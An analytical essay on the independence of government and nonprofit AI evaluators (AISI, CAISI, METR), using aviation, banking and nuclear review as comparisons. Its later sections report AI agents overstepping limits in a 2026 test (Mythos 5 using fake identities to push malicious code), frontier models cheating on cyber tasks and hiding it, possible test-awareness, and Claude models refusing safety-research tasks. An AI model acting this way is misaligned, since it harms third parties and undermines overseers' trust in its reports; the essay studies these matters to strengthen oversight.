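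Secondments, in which a lab temporarily lends an employee to an institute, would create a closer tie to the lab than ordinary recruitment. The lab might still pay the employee, who would expect to return there, much as Boeing's unit members depended on Boeing while they worked for the FAA. AISI's public description of its staff doesn't mention secondments from labs. If an institute does use them, it would be safer to have secondees explain how a system works than grade it.

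### What the rules forbid

US conflict-of-interest law applies different rules at each stage of a tester's career. For example, a researcher might leave Lab A for CAISI while still owning shares in Lab A, test models for two years, and then join Lab B.

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive-branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that would affect their financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. Government ethics regulations exempt small holdings, up to $15,000 in matters that involve specific companies, but only if the shares are publicly traded. A researcher who joins a government institute with shares in a private lab would therefore have to sell them, stay out of work that could affect their value, or obtain a waiver. Selling can be difficult because private companies often restrict who may buy their shares and when.

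The restriction makes sense because lab shares can be worth far more than a government salary. If the researcher holds $2 million in Lab A shares and a bad test report would reduce the company's value by 5%, reporting bad results honestly would cost the researcher $100,000. Shares in Lab A also give the researcher a reason to be harsh on Lab B, if the two compete.

Even with the shares sold, the researcher should normally avoid cases involving Lab A for a year after leaving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise an exception, and a small institute will be tempted to grant one because a former employee may understand Lab A's systems better than anyone else on the staff.

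When the researcher starts discussing a job with Lab B, the law treats Lab B's financial interests like the researcher's own. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* lists recusal during job negotiations among the main duties of federal employees. But this duty begins only when the researcher starts looking for a job. Patent examiners were lenient even toward nearby firms that never hired them, and a rule about negotiations would probably miss much of that leniency.

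Post-employment rules restrict what former officials do in a new job but generally don't stop them from taking it. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describes a lifetime ban on representing others in specific matters that the official personally handled. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their former agency to influence it, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Former officials may still advise their new employer behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes.

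For most employees, senior status depends on basic pay, excluding bonuses and the supplement for expensive cities. The threshold was a little over $195,000 in 2025, so many of CAISI's testers probably fall below it and are not covered by the one-year ban.

Some officials appear to stay below that threshold deliberately. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found unusual clusters of employees just under the threshold in 35 agencies. They estimate that 31% of staff in those agencies accepted lower pay to avoid the ban, giving up about $11,000 on average. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and a cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended, which is good evidence that the ban caused it.

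Agencies with clusters also imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues consider more consistent with leniency than with expertise. This evidence is weaker, because those agencies differ from others in many ways and may need fewer forms. It does show that officials think about outside jobs long before they leave.

A ban on contact also doesn't stop Lab B from learning how CAISI designs its tests, which could help it far more than having the researcher lobby CAISI. Confidentiality rules forbid the researcher to share secret questions, but the researcher can't deliberately forget them. When a tester leaves for a lab, the institute would be wise to replace any held-back test that person had seen.

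Britain relies less on criminal law. Its Business Appointment Rules require some civil servants to seek approval before taking an outside job, for example when they have dealt officially with the new employer or know its competitors' secrets. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on jobs for former ministers and the most senior officials. The government then abolished it, and the Civil Service Commission took over the officials' cases. Less senior staff, who probably include most of AISI's testers, apply to their own department.

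For up to two years after an official leaves, the department can require a waiting period or forbid them to lobby the government. Breaking these conditions is not in itself a crime. Under the Civil Service Management Code, officials who hold shares in a lab must declare them if their work could raise the shares' value, and must follow instructions about keeping or selling them. This lets a department judge each case on its merits, but outsiders have to trust that it judged strictly even though it also wants to fill the post.

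### The cost of longer bans

A government could remove most of the temptation by forbidding testers to work for labs for several years after they leave. It would then have to recruit from a small pool, and only those willing to accept the ban. deHaan and colleagues warn that stopping such moves at the SEC would probably mean paying higher wages or losing the best lawyers.

The available estimates suggest that modest rules deter few recruits. Using a model, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that abolishing the existing US restrictions would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarises another version of the work, puts the rise in leniency at almost 3% and estimates that tightening the rules would shrink the supply of recruits by 0.14%. But these figures cover the whole federal workforce, and most federal employees have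 no prospect of a job at an AI lab. They also concern limits on what former officials may do for an employer, which burden them much less than a ban on taking the job.

Suppose a researcher could earn $600,000 a year at a lab or $150,000 at an institute or university. Two years at the institute would cost the researcher $900,000 in lost pay. A one-year ban on working at a lab afterward would raise that to $1.35 million, and a two-year ban to $1.8 million. A one-year ban on contacting the institute would cost almost nothing, because most lab jobs don't require lobbying. These salaries are invented, but they show why economists could find that the present rules barely affect recruitment, while a ban on lab jobs might affect it severely.

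People who don't mind a ban on moving to AI labs may also differ from those who do. Some will care deeply about public service, which is good for independence. Others may accept the ban because no lab wants to hire them. An institute with too many people in the second group might be free of conflicts of interest but unable to find important flaws.

Even without such bans, regulators struggle to keep good people. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of people who began working in bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who began two decades later. The most highly educated tended to leave soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* cautions that restricting moves could make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff.

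A shorter or narrower ban would cost the researcher less. In the example above, six months away from all labs would add $225,000 to the researcher's losses, and the institute could make up some of that by continuing to pay a salary. If the ban covered only labs whose models the researcher had recently tested, the researcher might be able to join a different lab at once and lose nothing from the ban. But an experienced tester at a small institute may well have worked on every leading lab's models, in which case the narrow ban would cover all of those labs.

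## How government institutes and AI labs develop evaluations together

An institute can test only what a lab lets it see, no matter whom it employs. Governments and labs therefore negotiate access first, and the terms they agree on limit what any later test can find.

### From access to publication

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models, and officials had to work out what this meant. TIME reported that they asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the network, because these allow a deeper examination than sending a model questions. The labs refused, since giving weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials dropped the request when they realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted. They privately conceded that asking had been a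 mistake, and thought it more important to stay on good terms with the labs.

Officials also worried that lab staff could watch the tests, because the models ran on the labs' computers. A lab that knew the questions might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the labs eventually agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and government testers agreed not to enter classified information. For example, testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. This gave the tests some protection, but AISI presumably had to trust the labs not to keep logs.

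AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates how the work is divided once a lab has granted access. Anthropic supplied the model, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI wrote the main test, a simulated 32-step attack on a network. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

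AISI does not certify models as safe, so the result didn't count as a pass or a fail. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME in early 2025 that the science wasn't strong enough to rule out all risks. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and Anthropic decided who could use it.

Anthropic controlled the access and the release, and AISI controlled the test. This division is better than the one used for the 737 MAX, where Boeing's own unit accepted many of the certification plans. It is less clear who could change the report. Britain's published agreements with the labs contain no rule on whether a lab may read a draft, comment on it or ask for cuts. A lab has good reasons to comment, such as correcting an error or protecting a trade secret. A right to make cuts would be more worrying, and readers of an AISI report can't tell whether the lab had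 one.

### What the agreements contain

The first US agreements date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The memoranda also provide for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks, which comes close to designing the methods together. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

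In May 2026 the renamed US center, CAISI, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

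NIST announced the US agreements without including their text. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the May announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

Britain has published three memoranda in full, but they contain little about testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI belongs, signed all of them:

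- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues the company's research collaboration with AISI.
- Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI and AISI may set up a programme for sharing technical information.
- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes further, with "priority technical access" for AISI to the company's frontier models. It runs for 36 months.

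None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and all of them combine safety research with plans to use the labs' products in public services. Google DeepMind, for instance, will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. A department that hopes to use a lab's products has some reason to prefer a test report that raises few concerns. The Google DeepMind memorandum addresses conflicts of interest only in future procurement. CAISI has a similar double role, since the commerce secretary made it both the industry's tester and its main point of contact in government. None of this shows that anyone pressed either institute to soften a finding.

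### What joint work found

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how government testers at the two institutes had helped them find and fix vulnerabilities. AISI said both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic had also supplied internal security information and systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers tried to get around early versions of Anthropic's safeguards.

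According to CyberScoop, one weakness was so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. This is good evidence that early access can make a product safer. The account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from appearing to take tests seriously, but companies are usually reluctant to admit that their safeguards needed rebuilding.

This work also carries a greater self-review threat than the Mythos Preview test did. An institute that tells a lab an attack succeeded is only giving advice, but one that helps choose the replacement safeguard may later have to test it. The AI Security Institute lists among its strengths that its access to labs lets it "support their safety-related decisions", which could mean either reporting successful attacks or helping to choose safeguards.

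AISI also publishes general guidance, including a 2024 template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking abilities. Publishing a template seems less risky than helping one lab with its own argument, since other labs and outside researchers can read and criticise it.

The results of joint work also appear in system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that it couldn't disclose, since some of its testing concerns national security. But by Transformer's count, AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding comparison uses a figure of about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, which is its $10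 million budget plus half of a two-year loan. The bill that a House committee approved in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

AISI can also draw on more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. This should make it less dependent on the labs than many academics are, although it still needs their models.

Some of AISI's research has made its tests stricter. In summer 2026 it reported that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the agent's measured ability. Earlier tests with low limits had therefore probably made some models look less capable than they were. AISI published this finding even though it made the institute's own past results harder to interpret.

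### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced AI models' hacking abilities. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. These details come from Senator Ted Budd's letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

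CAISI is not one of the three agencies, but Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards that followed. The Brennan Center warned that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

The order provides for a voluntary framework under which the government may see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that this is a licensing system in practice. That is plausible, because few labs would feel free to refuse a voluntary test after what happened that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Anthropic suspended access for every customer, as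 RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains, and did not restore it until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration declined to publish its framework and that groups on both the left and the right asked for its release. A formal licence would at least come with published conditions. Unless the government publishes its standard, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying that standard leniently or favouring one lab.

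Gatekeeping makes a bad result more expensive for a lab. Suppose a critical report from an advisory institute costs a lab $2 million in extra work, while failing a test required for release costs it $50 million. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the lab would then spend up to 25 times as much to prevent the bad result. It would also have more reason to withhold unflattering information and to train its model on anything it learned about the test. But it could no longer punish the tester by withdrawing access, because it would need the tester's approval to launch.

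Joint design also becomes riskier when a test is used for licensing rather than research, because a lab that shares its expertise by suggesting tasks is helping to design a test it must pass. The tester has more to lose by admitting that a licensing test was faulty, since the fault may have let a dangerous model through or held back a safe one.

One way to limit these problems is to have one body run the tests and another decide on release. The US government did something like this in June. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the Anthropic model days before the restrictions, but that its work had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. If so, the problem resembles the FAA cases in which managers overruled their specialists.

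Classifying the tests makes it hard for a lab to train a model on the questions, but it may also prevent labs and outside researchers from noticing badly written ones.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more formal system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline for legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

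Evaluators inside a lab could examine models before the lab uses them internally, instead of waiting until the public release. They might also be able to run deeper tests. Irving told TIME that, with the access AISI had in early 2025, some experiments could take place only at the labs. Evaluators who could read the original logs would also depend less on the lab's summary.

Bank supervision is the obvious warning that close contact can make reviewers deferential, although the deference at the New York Fed may have had other causes. It would also matter who employed the evaluators, because lab employees would resemble Boeing's unit members, whereas government employees would at least not depend on the lab for their pay.

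David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term partly fits in Stigler's original sense, because an established lab can bear the cost of testing and delay more easily than a new rival. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which makes it less likely that the aim is a lenient reviewer.

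### AISI's investigation of its own test

In July 2026 AISI had to judge a test it had designed. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models through them 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. A week later, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

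| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

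A shorter test could easily have missed all this. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 9 of every 43 runs, five runs would reveal nothing with probability $(34/43)^5$, or about 31%. If only one run in 43 leads to something as serious as the attack on the software project, ten runs would miss it with probability $(42/43)^{10}$, or about 79%. (The real runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.)

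AISI admitted several faults in its test design. It had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the task look unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Boeing made a similar mistake when it carried over its assumptions about pilots from earlier aircraft.

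This is a fairly encouraging example of self-review, since AISI criticised its own test within a week. But it had little choice about disclosing the attack, because GitHub and members of the public had seen parts of it. Its admission about the prompts is better evidence of candour, since outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. AISI also said it planned to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident.

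In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Later that month, Anthropic pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Both statements were fair, and both drew attention to the test as well as the model.

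On 23 October the two organisations published separate investigations of the model's behaviour. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the original test in simulation and questioned models about its limits. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results.

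Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation. This is reasonable, but it also suits AISI, because it makes the failure look more like a problem with the model and less like a result of an unrealistic test.

Anthropic has the opposite interest, so the points on which the two accounts agree are more credible than either account alone. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine runs and affected real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One possible reason, which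 Anthropic would naturally prefer, is better training. The other is that newer models more often recognise when they are being tested, in which case their good behaviour may not last outside a test.

The two organisations' opposing interests don't help with every question. Both want their collaboration to continue, so neither has much reason to ask whether outsiders should have more say over it.

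### Signs of capture

AISI has repeatedly published findings that labs would rather not see. In July 2026, it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not disclose it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had let it test before release, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If AISI were softening its reports to protect its access, it would probably not have published this finding.

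Some of AISI's findings are weaker evidence of independence. A report that a model is unusually good at hacking may alarm the public, but it also shows customers and investors that the lab has built something powerful. Such reports also help AISI, because a government is more likely to fund an institute that keeps finding dangers. Findings about cheating or broken safeguards are harder for a lab to use as advertising. AISI has also published reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, although two Claude models often refused to take part.

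Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, four weeks after the incident report, without first giving the model to AISI. The Financial Times described this as a first for a major model, according to The Next Web. Political pressure from Washington explains the decision better than retaliation for the report does. The White House had reportedly asked labs to hold new models back from AISI, and US organisations did receive Mythos 5.1 before launch. OpenAI, which the report had also embarrassed, gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra at around the same time. Political pressure is still a problem for AISI, because it can lose access to a model however tactful its reports are.

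There is less evidence about delayed releases. AISI often doesn't disclose whether a lab acted on its findings, so a lab could have postponed a launch on AISI's advice without the public knowing. The best-known US interventions of 2026 came from the White House and the Commerce Department, and CAISI's tests seem to have played a small part in them.

The clearest case of labs preventing a kind of test is their refusal in 2023 to hand over model weights. Officials gave way partly to stay on good terms with the labs, which is how one would expect regulatory capture to begin. But the labs also had a serious security argument, and officials could still run the tests they wanted. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is weak evidence of capture because it doesn't show that the decision harmed the public.

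CAISI's silence is more troubling, but it seems to result more from political control than from pressure by the labs. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. The pause was not complete, since CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment in July that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. One report is too few to show that officials were publishing only results that flattered American companies. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) also complained in an August letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which doesn't fit that pattern.

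The biggest obstacle to judging either institute is that outsiders don't know what it left unpublished. For example, TIME learned from unnamed sources that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release. Suppose an institute completes 40 evaluations and publishes ten, five of them critical. Readers can't tell from those ten how many of the other 30 were critical. If 15 were, the published reports are a fair sample. If 25 were, the institute has published half of its favourable results but only a sixth of its critical ones.

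The British government doesn't release the figures that would distinguish these possibilities. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

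## Second reviewers who took no part in the plan

When a reviewer has become too close to a developer, one remedy is second-tier review, in which a body that took no part in the plan examines both the developer's case and the first reviewer's judgement of it. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has done this for nuclear reactors since the 1950s.

### How the reactor committee works

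The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints up to 15 members to the committee for four-year terms. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, the members choose their own chairman and are paid by the day. They probably have less to lose by annoying the NRC than career employees do. The U.S. Code also requires the committee to set up two-year fellowships for engineers and scientists who work on particular tasks, which gives it some technical help of its own.

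By law the committee must review applications to build or run power reactors and report on them publicly. It also advises on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. NRC staff review an application first, often for years. The committee then reads their evaluation and questions both them and the applicant. For example, when it examined the steam generator of a new NuScale reactor, it held a subcommittee meeting in February 2020 and a full meeting in March, and talked to both the staff and the company (ACRS, *NuScale Area of Focus*, 2020).

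The committee gives its conclusions in a letter. NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* lists that year's letters alongside the staff's responses. In one response, the NRC staff quoted the committee's conclusions and answered each one, so anyone can check what the committee asked for and whether the staff agreed.

The committee reports directly to the commissioners, and the staff have no authority over it. But it can only advise, so the commissioners may license a reactor that the committee thinks is unsafe.

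### The Fermi 1 permit

In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. A much smaller experimental reactor of the same general type had partly melted in Idaho the year before, and nobody fully understood why. The committee was then an informal adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. In June it wrote that it lacked the information to be sure Fermi 1 could operate at that site without endangering the public.

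The AEC also had the job of promoting nuclear power. It issued a construction permit in August, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before they ran the reactor. It kept the committee's letter from the public, and Congress learned of the committee's doubts from one of the AEC's commissioners, Thomas Murray.

In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act, required it to review each power reactor application and made its reports public. Labour unions challenged the Fermi 1 permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Two justices dissented, warning that once the companies had invested millions, the momentum would be on their side. Much the same worry applies to a reviewer who approves a plan in March and has to reject the result in September.

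In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow in Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove the committee right, because the committee mainly feared a meltdown violent enough to breach the containment, and the containment held. The AEC may have had a defensible case for the permit, but its case for hiding the letter was much weaker, since an adviser without a veto can influence a decision only if other people know the advice.

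### Boron in the NuScale reactor

NuScale's reactor is a better test of what the committee adds, because the NRC's staff already knew the design well. NuScale had started talking to them in 2008, eight years before it applied for certification. The application was 12,000 pages long, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*.

The cooling water in NuScale's reactor contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. In some accidents, the water boils in the core, leaving the boron behind, and the steam condenses elsewhere. If enough of this diluted water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

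The committee raised the problem in March 2020, more than three years after NuScale applied. NuScale responded by changing its emergency cooling system. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, attributes the changes to the committee's comments. Lu, an NRC engineer, wrote the document to support a formal objection to the approval of those changes, so at least one staff member was also worried. Lu had to challenge colleagues through an internal procedure, whereas the committee could write publicly to the NRC's chairman.

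ACRS issued its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* on 29 July 2020. The committee supported approval but identified "several potentially risk-significant items" that were unfinished, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. One was a strategy for recovering from an accident without sending diluted water into the core. The committee asked to review this later, along with the performance of the emergency cooling valves and an updated risk assessment. The staff acknowledged the request on 25 August and approved the design that month.

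In an October memo, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, committee member March-Leuba (2020) recommended ways to evaluate the added risk. In November, ACRS (2020) wrote to the staff again about their August reply. The NRC certified the design in January 2023.

The change to the cooling system is good evidence that the committee improved the design. It is much weaker evidence that years of contact with NuScale had made the staff less alert, because the problem is subtle and a reviewer who had never met the company might have missed it too. The committee also had some familiarity with NuScale, but it had made no agreement with the company about how to prove the reactor safe, so it could question that proof without reversing itself.

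### Delay, duplication and the 2025 order

A May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC required the agency to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum. Reviews must now focus on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC page that quotes the order. An earlier NRC page listed four main purposes for the committee, including reviewing general safety matters on its own initiative.

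The committee has begun to implement the order. It now counts reports on new reactors and proposed safety standards as its minimum duties, and the commissioners may refer other work to it. It remains independent of the staff, and eCFR's *§ 1.13 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, in a version current to July 2026, still allows 15 members. The most worrying change is probably to the reviews it started itself, because a second reviewer who examines only what the regulator refers is unlikely to find a problem the regulator hasn't thought of.

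It is reasonable to argue that the committee duplicates work, especially for familiar designs. The NRC's engineers have usually spent years on an application before the committee sees it. They and the applicant must then prepare for more meetings and answer more letters, and the delay costs the applicant money. Delay may also harm the public if the new reactor would have replaced a coal plant. The Breakthrough Institute complained that NuScale's licensing had taken five years even though the design is a smaller, simpler version of reactors that the NRC has regulated for decades. But that total doesn't show how much time the committee added, and the staff approved the design only a month after the committee's report.

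Limiting the committee to novel issues would still have let it examine the boron problem. The limit would work less well if a developer described something new as old, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

### When a second review adds anything

Whether a second review merely repeats the first depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious flaw with probability $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. If $r$ is 0, the errors are unrelated. If $r$ is 1, the reviewers always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is

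$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

The first term is the probability for two unrelated reviewers, and the second is the covariance between their errors. If each reviewer misses one flaw in five, so that $m = 0.2$, the results are:

| Correlation $r$ | Probability that both miss the flaw | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

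This gives a rough way to judge the complaint about delay. Suppose one application in ten contains a serious flaw and each second review costs $30 million. At $r = 0$ the second reviewer catches a flaw that the first missed in 1.6% of applications, so the review pays for itself if such a flaw would cost more than about $1.9 billion. At $r = 0.5$ the break-even cost rises to $3.75 billion, and at $r = 1$ the review is never worth the money. A severe reactor accident could easily cost more than either sum. (The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the second reviewer's advice, which the AEC didn't do in 1956.)

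A second reviewer doesn't have to be as good as the first. If the first misses 20% of flaws and the second misses 40%, but their errors are unrelated, both miss $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$. That is better than the 12% missed by two reviewers who each miss 20% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. So a testing institute might gain more from a competent outsider with a different background than from another expert who learned the subject in the same lab.

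Shared data can produce a high correlation even between reviewers who never meet. Suppose 10% of flaws leave no trace in the developer's files, so anyone who relies on those files will miss them. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining flaws, independently of the other. Each then misses 20% of all flaws, and both miss about 11%, so $r$ is about 0.44. Adding a third such reviewer would reduce the share that all of them miss only to 10.1%. A second reviewer of MCAS who read only what Boeing had sent the FAA would have had the same problem, because that material did not include the ten-second simulator result.

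Shared training raises $r$ too. Test pilots at Boeing and the FAA knew the same guidance about four-second reactions, and a third group of test pilots might well have accepted it. A shared plan also raises $r$, because a second reviewer who only compares the test results with the agreed list won't notice a hazard missing from that list. The correlation is close to 1 when the second reviewer trusts the first, and QinetiQ did something similar when it signed off BAE's Nimrod reports without reading them. By contrast, none of the FDA's outside advisers recommended approving aducanumab, even though their briefing document mixed the agency's views with Biogen's.

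Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for safety reviewers. An institute could estimate it by giving both reviewers files that contain known flaws and counting how often they miss the same ones.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nearest equivalent in AI is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The comparison isn't exact, because METR checks a first judgement made by Anthropic's own staff, whereas the reactor committee checks a government regulator.

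In August 2026 Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), covering February to July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The estimate rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. Anthropic also included a review by its own model, Claude, whose errors are probably closely correlated with Anthropic's.

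On behalf of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities will stop holding as the models improve.

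The second reviewers were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is a good argument for letting an outsider read the internal version.

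Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Still, the reactor committee can publish without an applicant's permission.

The October review's main weakness is that METR and Anthropic relied on the same evidence. METR had evidence of its own in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Those tests should have made its errors less correlated with Anthropic's.

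In May METR also recommended changes to the survey. If Anthropic adopts them, METR will later have to judge a method it helped to design, which is a mild form of the self-review threat. Publishing the advice reduces this threat because other people can criticise it. METR (2026) went further in March, when it published separate reviews of two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage, so readers could compare its judgement before and after Anthropic's revisions.

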